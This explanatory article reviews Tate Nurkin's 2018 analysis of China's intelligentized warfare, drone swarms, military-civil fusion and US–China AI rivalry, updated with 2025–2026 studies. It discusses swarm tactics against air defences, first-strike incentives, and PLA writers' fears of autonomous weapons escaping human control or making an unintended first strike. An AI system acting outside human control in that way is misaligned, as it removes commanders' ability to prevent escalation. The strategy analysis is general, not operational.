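# Tate Nurkin on China's intelligentized warfare and the US–China military AI competition

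## Who is Tate Nurkin, and what does he mean by intelligentized warfare?

Tate Nurkin is an American defence analyst who writes about military technology and the US–China rivalry. Much of his work concerns intelligentized warfare. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses this term for a coming stage of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines shape how armies fight. Since 2018 Nurkin has argued that China sees this stage as a chance to change a military competition in which the United States holds most of the advantages.

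According to his Atlantic Council biography, Nurkin worked at the contractors SAIC and Booz Allen Hamilton before spending twelve years at Jane's, the defence information company, where he ran a centre for strategic assessments and futures studies from 2013. He founded a consultancy, OTH Intelligence Group, in March 2018 and is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He also designs scenario exercises and wargames.

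Two texts from 2018 contain most of his argument about China. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Nurkin, 2018) dates from 15 February, when he was still at Jane's. The commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security effects of relations with China. *China's Advanced Weapons Systems* (USCC, 2018) is a report that the commission ordered from Jane's and released in May. Nurkin wrote it with contributions from Kelly Bedard, James Clad, Cameron Scott and Jon Grevatt.

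The Atlantic Council published his later papers. He and Stephen Rodriguez wrote *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), which proposes an American strategy for AI. He published another paper in 2020, with support from the French defence company Thales, and another in 2022. He and Julia Siegel then wrote *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), about people and autonomous machines sharing military tasks. He seems to have said little or nothing in public about China and military AI in 2025 or 2026, so the views below date from 2018, and he may have changed some of them.

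### Three transitions

Nurkin told the commission that China's military was going through three changes at once. It was shifting from defending land territory to controlling the "near seas" off its coast through anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of weapons and tactics to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or limit their movement within it. It was also building forces that can operate far from home; Nurkin pointed to deployments in the Gulf and the Indian Ocean, and to China's first overseas base, in Djibouti. The third change came from AI and related technologies, which he thought were changing the nature of conflict.

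Nurkin treated maritime denial as the most urgent problem because American forces already faced it. China had deployed the DF-21D and DF-26, ballistic missiles designed to hit ships at long range, and the United States projects power in Asia largely through its aircraft carriers. Anti-satellite weapons are part of the same problem because American forces use satellites to communicate, navigate and aim weapons. In the findings the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released, Jane's judged counter-space weapons to be China's highest priority among the systems it examined, and expected AI and autonomous unmanned systems to become the main priority only in the long run.

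The AI transition would take longer, about 15 to 20 years, but Nurkin thought it might prove the most consequential, more because of its effect on competition than because of any particular weapon. The United States had long dominated the undersea domain, for instance, and had an extensive network of satellites, so a rival trying to match it in those areas would start from behind. If AI changes which capabilities decide a battle, part of that lead would no longer matter, and a country that invested early could move ahead without ever having caught up in those areas. Nurkin therefore put AI at the top of his list of American concerns, which ranked what could hurt the United States most over two decades. In the same year, Jane's put counter-space at the top of China's priorities, based on what Beijing most wanted in the near term.

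The transitions overlap in practice. Nurkin noted that drones serve all of them. Drones can watch a disputed reef, accompany a fleet into distant waters, or fly in the kind of autonomous group he expected on future battlefields.

### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

Informatized warfare is the PLA's term for war fought by forces linked through information networks. For example, a satellite spots a ship, a data link carries the position to a command post, an officer picks a weapon, and another link helps guide the missile. The side that moves information faster has the advantage, and the natural way to fight it is to cut its links. According to Nurkin, China had spent more than a decade preparing its forces for this kind of war.

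In intelligentized warfare, machines take over some of the interpreting and choosing that people do in the example above. Nurkin described "cognitive" and autonomous capabilities that would first add to the networked way of war and then, over about two decades, replace it. He also calls this cognitive warfare, which can mislead because many writers on China use that term for efforts to influence what people believe.

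"Supersede" is probably too strong. In 2020 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and its military commission, described the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain how each stage builds on the one before in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Mechanization supplies enough modern weapons. Informatization connects those weapons and draws data from them. This eventually produces more data than people can handle, so the PLA needs AI to manage it and to speed up decisions. On this account, an intelligentized army still depends on its networks, at least until its machines can act well without constant contact.

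Nurkin expects three kinds of capability from AI: a better understanding of the battlefield, relief for operators from routine tasks, and systems that adapt without human intervention. He cites the PLA writers Li Daguang and Pang Hongliang on the subject. The need for better understanding is the easiest to document. In 2018 he foresaw commanders facing too much information, of uneven quality, arriving ever faster, and the PLA has since sought help with this problem. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to see what it wanted from AI in command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests show only what the PLA wants, but they are better evidence of its intent than speeches are.

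Adaptation without human intervention is a much bigger claim, and one piece of Nurkin's evidence for it is weak. In his testimony he quoted Wang Changqing, of a Chinese state missile company, who told *China Daily* in 2016 that commanders would be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or "add more tasks to in-flight missiles". Nurkin took the last option to mean a missile that changes its target and route based on its own reading of the situation. But Wang said commanders would add the tasks. To accept new orders in flight, a missile needs a good data link and some onboard planning, but not the authority to choose a target.

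### The drone swarm, step by step

Nurkin's main example is the drone swarm, a group of linked drones that divide tasks among themselves and adapt when some are lost. The testimony describes drones that communicate with one another and carry out a mission without outside control.

The drones start by splitting the work. Some carry cameras or other sensors, some carry weapons or jammers, and some are expendable. The expendable ones fly at the enemy's air defences to make them "light up". A radar that switches on to track a drone reveals its position, so an armed drone or a missile fired from far outside the area can hit it. Before the armed drones have done anything, the defender must choose between exposing its radar this way and keeping it off, which is safer but leaves it unable to guide a shot.

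Then the defender shoots down some of the drones. A conventional aircraft is out of the fight if it loses its radar or pilot, but a swarm has spares for each role, so in principle no single drone is a more valuable target than the others. If the swarm loses a third of its scouts, the rest can spread out to cover the gap, which is what Nurkin means by "self-healing". The drones may even switch to another mission in mid-flight.

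A swarm can also overwhelm air defences by its size. Nurkin noted that swarm concepts of the time involved hundreds of drones, not dozens. An air-defence battery can track and engage only so many targets at once, and it carries a limited number of missiles. If a battery had 40 missiles ready to fire and never missed, a swarm of 119 would still have 79 drones left when the launchers were empty. In reality, the crew would also have to deal with jamming and decide which drones mattered while the drones changed tasks.

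Cost makes this worse. Nurkin took his figures from a magazine article about a swarm the Pentagon had tested (his text credits *Popular Mechanics*, his footnote *Popular Science*). In that example, an anti-air missile costs $45,000 and a Reaper, a large American drone, costs $18 million, or 400 times as much. But firing one missile at each drone in a swarm of 103 small commercial drones would cost about $4.6 million, and the defender spends more than the attacker whenever a drone costs less than $45,000. The comparison leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting, and $4.6 million is well worth spending to save a warship. The cost becomes a problem if the attacker can send new swarms faster than the defender can restock missiles.

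As evidence that China was heading this way, Nurkin cited a June 2017 test in which the state-owned China Electronics Technology Corporation flew 119 networked drones, then a world record. One of the company's engineers told state media that swarms would "change the rules of the game". The test was good evidence that Chinese engineers could keep a large group of drones connected in the air. The military case for swarms also depends on how they cope with jamming and gunfire, and Nurkin reported nothing about that.

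Eight years of research later, swarming was still in development, Wang and colleagues at RAND concluded. They based this on the problems studied in the PLA-affiliated papers they reviewed, which included path planning, collision avoidance, formation control and assigning targets within a swarm. For fast machine-aided decisions and cooperation among drones, they found conceptual discussion but no concrete applications. They also mention a programme on Chinese state television in January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real aircraft. One operator could control more than 200 drones that divided up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. That is closer to Nurkin's description than the 2017 record was, but it is a broadcast about a test, and a person remains in charge. RAND also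 observes that in the war in Ukraine people still fly most drones by hand, without coordination between the drones.

Nurkin's argument about cost has held up better. Other RAND researchers have suggested that AI may favour quantity over quality, and Wang and colleagues think China might already have an advantage in quantity because it leads the world in making cheap drones.

Nurkin's shorter example is cognitive electronic warfare, the use of AI to jam radars and radio links or to keep them working despite jamming. An ordinary jammer works best against signals its makers have already studied. A cognitive system would enter an area with no prior data on the enemy's equipment, identify the threats there, and devise a response on the spot. Nurkin described this as an American project and cited Jane's analysts who thought it would give the United States a decisive advantage. The PLA literature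 now covers parts of this problem. RAND lists Chinese studies on recognizing radar jamming, identifying an enemy radar's operating mode, and choosing countermeasures to jamming.

Somewhat oddly, one of his examples comes from an American project, and the prices in the other come from an American swarm. In 2018 he had better evidence of China's ambition than of its equipment.

### The view from Chinese texts

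Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, had written about many of the same topics for the same commission a year earlier. In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Kania (2017) described the PLA's ambition to move from informatization to "intelligentization". She also raised the possibility of "swarm warfare" against major American platforms such as aircraft carriers, so neither the concept nor the swarm scenario originated with Nurkin. Kania worked largely from Chinese sources: military newspapers, purchasing notices, announcements by research institutes, and the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

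Kania was more cautious about hardware. A high proportion of the drones then in PLA service were small tactical models, and Chinese industry still appeared to have trouble with engines, sensors and data links. Data links matter a great deal for swarms, because the drones have to keep communicating while an opponent tries to stop them. She also warned that public information about systems in development was often dubious, and that outsiders could not easily tell which systems the PLA would buy.

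Later doctrine moved in the direction both of them described. China's National Defense University published its own *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads it as a decisive turn because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This supports Nurkin's view of what the PLA is preparing for, but it doesn't show how far the preparations have got.

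For a RAND study, Wang and three colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with public statements by senior officers. They found that the PLA mainly wants AI for its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The articles discuss adding AI to the individual steps, combining information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, coordinating groups of machines, and moving data between them.

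Some PLA writers go as far as Nurkin does. Two from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command imagine software that takes a live list of targets, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes itself, "autonomously closing the kill chain". Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect groups of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in war.

Others are more cautious. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, points out that an AI model cannot take responsibility for anything, so its users have to understand its limits and settle who is accountable. Wang and colleagues also found PLA authors worrying about scarce battlefield data, invented outputs, fake signals planted by an enemy, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system selects. One article predicted that AI would "change the nature of the fog of war", not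 that it would lift it. These doubts bear directly on Nurkin's expectation of a better understanding of the battlefield.

The official line also keeps people in command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that the PLA's own newspaper has promised this for years, but that the promise may no longer hold. One plausible reason is that the PLA distrusts its officers' judgement, which gives it a motive to rely on machines. Its long-standing complaint, known as the "five incapables", is that officers struggle to judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. RAND suggests watching whether the PLA turns to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses, though it thought that the AI of late 2025 was still too brittle for full tactical autonomy.

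RAND acknowledges a limit of its method, which is that journal articles may not match what units do. A military with a working swarm would have good reasons to keep it out of the journals, so the lack of published applications is only modest evidence that none exist.

Nurkin's account of the PLA's intentions mostly follows Kania's earlier analysis of Chinese texts. He adds an assessment of what those intentions would mean for the United States. He connects AI to competition under the sea, in space, between missiles and missile defences, and over the electromagnetic spectrum. He also asks how a swarm would affect an air-defence budget and explains why a country that is behind might prefer a new kind of war. His testimony leaves out logistics, however. RAND found reports from several regions of PLA units already using AI to manage their supplies, so logistics was the most visible part of intelligentization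 by mid-2025.

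## How does he think China acquires military AI, and who does he think is ahead?

Much of the technology that an intelligentized army needs is civilian. Software that helps a warehouse robot find its way can also help a drone fly without satellite navigation, and the people who write it mostly work for companies and universities. To get such software from them, China uses a policy called military-civil fusion, which moves technology, people and money between the civilian and defence sectors.

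Nurkin focused mostly on the transfer of civilian technology to the military. He told the commission that new weapons often started from products made by high-tech firms and applied research institutes. If so, China's arms makers gain from almost anything that strengthens the country's civilian technology, including foreign research partnerships with no stated military purpose.

### Why China makes progress, and what holds it back

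In his May 2018 report for the commission, Nurkin attributed China's progress in advanced weapons to a sense of vulnerability, direction from the top, heavy funding, and access to foreign technology and talent.

Nurkin's testimony gives two examples of how a sense of vulnerability motivates China to pursue new technology. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, deepened Beijing's fear of being hacked, which helps to explain its interest in quantum encryption. China also believed that American missile defences were weakening its ability to deter an attack, so it worked on hypersonic glide vehicles, which are manoeuvring warheads that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and are hard to intercept.

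Nurkin quoted General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that China was willing to spend "tens to hundreds of billions of dollars" on hypersonics. Nurkin added that China could spend on favoured programmes "more or less without meaningful constraint". Nurkin's claim is hard to take literally. Selva's range is too wide to be informative, and money can't quickly produce people who know how to use it.

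Nurkin reported a shortage of AI experts in China, along with research fraud and a fragmented state defence industry. Fraud makes China's progress harder to measure, because counts of Chinese papers include the fraudulent ones. In his testimony, he conceded that critics had legitimate doubts about the quality of some Chinese AI research and about how researchers cite one another, but he thought China's growing influence on the field was real. In a fragmented industry, state groups that guard their own work will struggle to combine sensors, software and weapons in one system.

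Military-civil fusion is partly a way for the PLA to rely less on China's state-owned defence conglomerates. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that these conglomerates have historically struggled with the technologies that intelligentization requires, and that the PLA increasingly looks to commercial firms instead.

### The 2017 AI plan

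The clearest example of direction from the top is the *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan has three phases, each with a target for the size of the AI industry and of the industries that use AI.

| Phase ends | Main aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
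| 2025 | Make major advances in theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Under the targets, the core industry would grow almost sevenfold between 2020 and 2030 and the related industries tenfold, so the planners expected most of the money to come from using AI in the rest of the economy.

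Nurkin compared this timetable with that of Made in China 2025, an industrial policy whose three stages run until 2049. He took the AI plan's shorter timetable as a sign of how healthy Chinese AI research and industry seemed. He placed military uses in its final phase, although the plan also calls for wide use of AI in national defence, among other fields, by 2025. The plan's industry targets are a poor guide to military strength, because a company that sells shopping recommendations counts towards them while a classified targeting system may not.

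### Lawful channels, pressure and theft

Nurkin told the commission that cyber-theft, solicitation and espionage were still highly effective, but that "predominantly licit" methods had become vital to China's military modernization. He listed scientific agreements with foreign governments and universities, Chinese students in the United States, delegation visits, conferences and trade shows, open sources, joint ventures with Western companies, and China's dual-use space programme. Elsewhere he added the research centres that Chinese companies had opened around Silicon Valley and the recruitment of Chinese nationals from American companies and universities.

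The lawful channels are harder to police than theft because nobody involved has a reason to complain. They are also harder to assess, because a student who earns a degree in California and goes home to work for an online shop has used the same channel as one who joins a missile institute. Nurkin did not estimate how much of this knowledge ends up in weapons, so it is difficult to say how much any single channel should worry the United States.

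Nurkin noted that China could use the appeal of its market to make American companies form joint ventures and share the data they collected in China. In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency similarly attributed part of China's military progress to laws that required foreign companies to share technical knowledge in return for market access, Kristin Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Joint ventures can fall between free exchange and theft, because the companies agreed to the terms but would have given up a very large number of customers by refusing.

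His evidence on outright theft is thinner. He cited a US Defense Security Service report which found that attempts to obtain technology from American contractors in 2016 focused on electronics, aeronautic systems, and command and communications technology. But the report named only regions, and Nurkin assumed in a footnote that the figures for East Asia and the Pacific described China. China probably accounted for much of the activity, but other countries in the region also want American technology.

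As an example of lawful acquisition, Nurkin cited an April 2017 agreement between the state-owned China Electronics Technology Corporation (CETC) and the University of Technology Sydney to set up a joint research centre. CETC would provide $20 million over five years, presumably in Australian dollars, since the figure comes from the university's announcement. The centre would work on big data, quantum computing and communications, AI, robotics, and advanced materials and electronics.

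Two of the topics show why this could interest an army. Simultaneous localization and mapping lets a robot map an unfamiliar place while tracking its own position there. A civilian robot can use this to inspect a tunnel, and a drone can use it to keep navigating when an enemy jams its satellite signal. Electromagnetic metamaterials are structures designed to bend or absorb radio waves in unusual ways. They can improve a phone antenna and may also help hide an aircraft from radar.

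CETC has civilian businesses too, but it belongs to China's defence industry. It flew the 119-drone swarm two months after signing the agreement, too soon for the swarm to have come out of the new centre. The case shows that a Chinese arms maker could openly pay for research at a foreign university in fields it needed, but Nurkin did not trace any result from Sydney to a Chinese weapon.

He presented the centre as one example of much wider scientific cooperation between China and other countries. China's science ministry said in January 2017 that it had scientific relationships with 158 countries and regions, and formal intergovernmental agreements with 111 of them. The ministry said these let China "integrate into the global network of scientific and technological innovation", and Nurkin concluded that they fed military-civil fusion. Some surely did, but most governments describe scientific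 cooperation in roughly those words, and many of the 111 agreements will be of no use to an army.

### His verdict in 2018

Nurkin judged in February 2018 that the United States still led the world in AI overall, especially in "core concepts", and that China had not fully closed the gap. But he wrote that the prospect of China catching and then surpassing the United States in military applications of AI over the next decade or more "should not be discounted or dismissed". He worried that China could trail in fundamental research and still be quicker to put the results into weapons.

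Elsewhere in the testimony he described how China could win the race to "the commanding heights of cognitive warfare by the start of the 2030s". In May the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission summarized the Jane's findings in similar terms. It said the United States kept an overall advantage in advanced weapons, but China was getting good at building things that exploit American weaknesses and would often be expensive to counter.

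Nurkin thought AI appealed to China because it offered a chance to avoid competing where America was strong, such as under the sea. He thought China also had some advantages in AI, including a very competitive technology industry, large amounts of data and a government willing to set priorities.

The argument holds only if the new contest is reasonably open, but the United States was preparing for it too. The Pentagon had already built its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve its technological lead, partly around AI. Its priorities included learning systems, combat teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack. Data also varies in its military value. Records of what people buy and watch are of little help in finding a submarine, and Wang and colleagues at RAND found PLA authors complaining about a shortage of battlefield data. AI also runs on advanced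 chips, an area of American strength that China has not been able to avoid.

### What the PLA has been trying to buy

The best recent evidence on that last point comes from the PLA's procurement documents. Probasco and colleagues searched a large set of them, using keywords and a language model, and picked out more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. After a language model translated the requests, the researchers read a large subset, checking against the original Chinese, to find those that concerned command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

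The researchers found the PLA experimenting broadly. It wanted software to predict unrest or political tension from news, social media and business data. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for face and gait recognition, and for tools to make and detect deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

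This is an example of military-civil fusion, and it looks different from the nearly unlimited spending that Nurkin described in 2018. The requests were unusually explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted to reach commercial firms that had never worked for it. A small company needs to know that a tool is for tracking ships before it can bid to build it.

Probasco and colleagues found that many of the requests targeted American strengths, with a focus on detecting US naval forces on and below the surface and countering US space systems. Nurkin had named both among the areas of competition that would shape the military balance. But his argument about changing the competition emphasized bypassing the American lead, while the PLA seems to be using AI to erode it in these areas. If AI makes submarines easier to find, China won't need to match the American fleet, but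 it will still have to win a contest under the sea.

The PLA was also looking for advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American processors, so its plan for intelligentized warfare depends partly on American hardware.

The study leaves out classified purchases, which could be the most important ones. The researchers did not count requests by category because many were vague or covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so others can't easily check how the researchers interpreted them.

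### Who is ahead in 2026

In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (April 2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing says the Chinese academic literature is frank about the overall gap with the United States in military AI, which China cannot currently close. Researchers who want funding have some reason to stress how far behind China is. Still, they can say so in print, which is notable given how much weight the leadership puts on intelligentization.

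Probably the strongest evidence for an American lead comes from the same article, where Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points to the war with Iran, in which the United States and Israel used AI to identify targets and plan missions. China's examples are an algorithm to cover blind spots in the frigate *Qinzhou*'s air defences and the televised test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. A military learns things about its systems in war that tests don't reveal. Davis also sees no reason why the PLA would not learn from what it has watched.

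Drone swarms may be an exception. According to Defense News, one analyst based in Taiwan thinks China may have surpassed the United States in AI for swarms. Swarms were Nurkin's main example of the new warfare, so a Chinese lead in them would be a large part of what he warned about. One analyst's tentative view is weak evidence, however, and RAND's review found Chinese swarming still in development. Both judgements could be right if American swarms are no further along.

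In July, Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Reuters found that military researchers had used the outputs of models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train Chinese defence systems. According to ChinaTechNews's summary of the story, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), part of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, and distillation was widely used.

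Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Developers write thousands of questions or tasks, send them to the large model, known as the teacher, and save its answers. They then train the small model, the student, on these pairs, adjusting its internal settings until it is likely to give the teacher's answers. In the original version of the technique, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible answers. The student can learn a lot from the text alone, particularly when the teacher writes out its reasoning.

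Suppose a naval institute wants a program that extracts each ship's type, position and heading from coastal station reports. It could invent 20,000 reports, have an American model process them, throw out the bad answers and train a small model on the rest. The small model would have far less general knowledge than the American one, but it might do this job nearly as well, and it could run on the institute's own computers with no connection to an American company. It would also reproduce any mistakes that the institute failed to catch. The method wouldn't help much with real Chinese sonar recordings if the American model had never been trained on any.

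TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* observes that distillation gets around export controls. Restrictions on chips make it expensive to build a leading model from scratch, but a student model needs only a small fraction of that computing power. Distillation doesn't quite match any of the channels on Nurkin's 2018 list, though it fits his broader claim that China uses foreign technology to speed up its own work. Whether it is lawful depends on how the researchers got the answers, for example whether they opened an account under false pretences or downloaded a collection that somebody else had published.

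The Reuters findings support both sides of the argument about who leads. Researchers choose the best teacher model they can get, so their choice of American models suggests those were better for the purpose. But a lead is worth less if a rival can easily copy the useful parts. Papers and patents are also weak evidence of what units in the field have received.

### His dated forecasts

Nurkin's 2018 texts contain three forecasts with dates. One has failed, and it is too early to judge the others.

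Nurkin's failed forecast was about hypersonic glide vehicles. In February 2018 he wrote that China's was not expected in service for several more years, "perhaps not until the late 2020s". He reported seven tests, six of them successful, but thought that China still had to solve the problems of manoeuvring and communicating at hypersonic speeds. China showed the DF-17, a missile that carries a glide vehicle, at a parade in October 2019, and the Pentagon later reported that the PLA had begun fielding it in 2020. Nurkin had hedged the late-2020s date with "perhaps", but two years is still sooner than "several more". He underestimated China in this case, although an analyst who warns Congress about China might be suspected of exaggerating what it can do.

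He also expected autonomous systems to overtake counter-space weapons as China's main priority in the late 2020s. That period has barely begun. The Georgetown study shows strong interest in both autonomy and countering American satellites, but it can't be used to rank them, because it covers only AI-related requests and doesn't count them by type. The forecast may be hard to score even in 2030, because a PLA request for AI that helps counter a satellite belongs to both categories.

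The broadest forecast came from the Jane's report. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Jane's said the United States had "a decade at most", ending in May 2028, to find answers to these Chinese weapons. Because the forecast is "at most" a decade, the time could already have run out, and the published finding includes no way to tell whether it has.

In 2018 Nurkin thought China's anti-ship missiles were vulnerable to attacks on their reconnaissance-strike complex, the sensors, communications, command systems and weapons that together find and hit a target. He was later a supporting author of a report on China's remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from a distance, which the commission released in December 2024. Atlantic Council's *Nurkin co-authors report on China’s remote sensing* (2025) describes the report as covering the rapid development of mature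 capabilities that serve China's economy, security and military modernization. If China has more sensors watching the Pacific, the United States would have to blind more of them to protect a carrier.

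## Why does he think the competition could make war more likely?

An attack on an opponent's sensors is most useful early in a war, so both sides have a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Between 2018 and 2020, Nurkin described several related worries, most of them about missiles, satellites and alliances. He wrote much less about how AI itself might cause a war.

### Weapons that reward striking first

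In 2018 Nurkin told the commission that hypersonic glide vehicles were "particularly destabilizing". Military planners saw them as unstoppable, and a country that can't shoot a missile down has to destroy it before launch or accept the loss of whatever it hits. Nurkin thought the belief that they were unstoppable was enough to encourage pre-emptive strikes, even if someone later found a defence. He worried most about times when US–China tension coincided with Chinese assertiveness in the South and East China Seas.

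As an invented example, suppose a government expects to lose 60 units in a war if it strikes first, 80 if the enemy does, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. Striking first makes sense only if the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60/80, or 75%. Now give both sides weapons that nobody can intercept, so that each expects to lose 30 if it strikes first and 90 if the enemy does. The threshold falls to 30/90, or about 33%. Each government now needs much less evidence to attack, and knows the same is true of the other, even though neither has become more aggressive.

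However, a weapon can be unstoppable without rewarding the side that fires first. No country has ever had a reliable defence against a large ballistic missile attack, yet the nuclear powers have not launched one, largely because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate. Nurkin's argument therefore holds only if a first strike would destroy much of the force the enemy would use to retaliate. That seems more plausible for a conventional war in the western Pacific, where American air power depends on a few carriers and large bases, than for a nuclear one.

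Some of the responses Nurkin considered could make the problem worse. One was "left of launch" intervention, or stopping a missile before it takes off. A Chinese commander who expects the United States to try this has a reason to fire early. Nurkin also thought the United States had little choice but to match China's hypersonic weapons, though by his own account China was building them partly to match an American programme and partly because it feared American missile defences. In January 2025 President Trump announced a major expansion of those defences, the "Golden Dome", according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If Nurkin read Beijing's motives correctly, China now has more reason to build hypersonic glide vehicles.

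### Attacks that blind

Nurkin warned that a successful campaign against American satellites would leave US forces unable to "see," "sense" or "hear," let alone aim. He listed four kinds of Chinese weapon: missiles fired from the ground, satellites that attack other satellites, directed energy, and hacking that could disable a satellite for several minutes, perhaps longer. A Chinese concept called integrated network electronic warfare combines cyberattacks, jamming, space weapons and physical strikes to create blind spots in an enemy's command system.

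Nurkin presented attacks on American satellites mainly as a way the United States could lose a war, but the threat of such attacks could also make war more likely. China would gain most by attacking the satellites at the outset, before they had guided any American weapons. The United States would be tempted to use its most precise weapons while it could still aim them. A force that has just lost its satellites also can't easily tell a limited attack from the start of a general one. Some American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so American leaders might mistake a strike meant to protect a Chinese fleet for preparation for a nuclear attack.

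The temptation to strike first depends on how much one attack can achieve. Nurkin described the American network as resilient and noted efforts to spread its work across a larger number of smaller satellites, which would make a first strike less rewarding. Autonomy could also help, because an enemy has less reason to cut a drone's data link if the drone can finish its mission without it, though commanders are also less able to call such a drone back.

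### Nervous allies and ambiguous attacks

Nurkin argued that doubts among American allies could make war more likely even without a surprise attack. The United States deters China partly by promising to defend its allies in Asia. If those allies came to doubt American superiority, Nurkin thought, they might hedge by moving closer to China or act more aggressively themselves. Hedging could persuade China that the United States would fight alone. A bolder ally could start a clash that drew the United States in.

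This is hard to test, because almost any change in an ally's behaviour would fit one prediction or the other. Nurkin had some evidence that China was trying to build ties in the region. He argued that China sold military drones abroad more to build relationships than to make money, and he cited Indonesian plans to buy armed ones. But Indonesia isn't an American treaty ally. Allies can also strengthen themselves and each other. In March 2026 President Macron announced a plan to enlarge France's nuclear arsenal and use it to strengthen the security of other European states, which is neither hedging towards a rival nor obviously aggression.

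In his 2020 Atlantic Council paper, Nurkin argued that new technology also blurs the line between peace and conflict. A hack that switches off a satellite for four minutes may look like a fault, and the victim has to decide whether to treat it as an attack. Unmanned vehicles create similar doubts. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. Seizing a crewed vessel would have been much more serious.

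A government risks less by testing its rival when no lives are at stake, and it may misjudge how far it can go. But ambiguity also lets the rival overlook an incident it doesn't want to fight over. The blurring argument is therefore a better explanation of why incidents might become more common than of why they would lead to war.

### What AI adds

Nurkin says little about how AI could drive escalation. In *A Candle in the Dark*, Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019) wrote that drone swarms and fully autonomous systems could upset carefully maintained military balances. But they put the loss of service-sector jobs first among AI's threats to political and social stability. In Nurkin's 2018 testimony, AI matters mostly because it could change who would win a war.

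The testimony contains the start of a better argument. Nurkin quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2017 that "surprise is going to be endemic" because the United States would not see many of its rivals' advances until it fought them. Work added that it would be "a bad day" if their AI turned out to be better.

Surprise is likely because nobody can count software the way they count missile silos in satellite photographs. Two drones that look identical may differ greatly in how well they cope with jamming, and an update can change either of them overnight without anyone outside noticing. Revealing a new capability may deter an army's enemy, but it also helps the enemy prepare a counter, so the army has good reason to keep it secret. The army may not even know how its own software will perform against someone trying to fool it.

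Each side can therefore underestimate or overestimate the other. Beijing may start a war that it wrongly expects to win because it underestimates American software. It may also overestimate that software and rush its own systems into service, or decide that waiting is dangerous. Nurkin used Work's remark to warn about Chinese surprises, but the United States could surprise China just as badly. Hidden capability also makes arms control harder. Inspectors can count launchers, but a government could show them one version of a program and keep using another.

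Experts on the same side also disagree about AI. Nurkin and Rodriguez cited a 2018 British defence ministry study of sixteen forces shaping future security. The study ranked AI first for impact and second for both uncertainty and disagreement among the contributing experts.

### What Chinese military writers fear

The PLA's own writers have discussed escalation more directly. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examines all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper, published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI. Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, found writers warning that unmanned weapons could escape human control or carry out an unintended first strike. They also feared that military operations could outpace political leaders, so that a crisis would escalate before anyone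 had decided that it should.

Takagi concludes that the PLA understands these dangers but is pursuing AI anyway, because it hopes to design a new kind of war and make its opponents fight by its rules. He also observes that the warnings resemble those in American articles. PLA authors may have learned them there, in which case the warnings are little evidence of problems with Chinese systems. Still, the military leadership's own newspaper printed them, so officers can evidently raise the subject. It is less clear whether doing so affects what Chinese engineers build.

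In more recent studies, Chinese military researchers worry more specifically that American AI could help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* found this concern when he reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed. Beijing relies on enough of its missiles surviving an attack to strike back.

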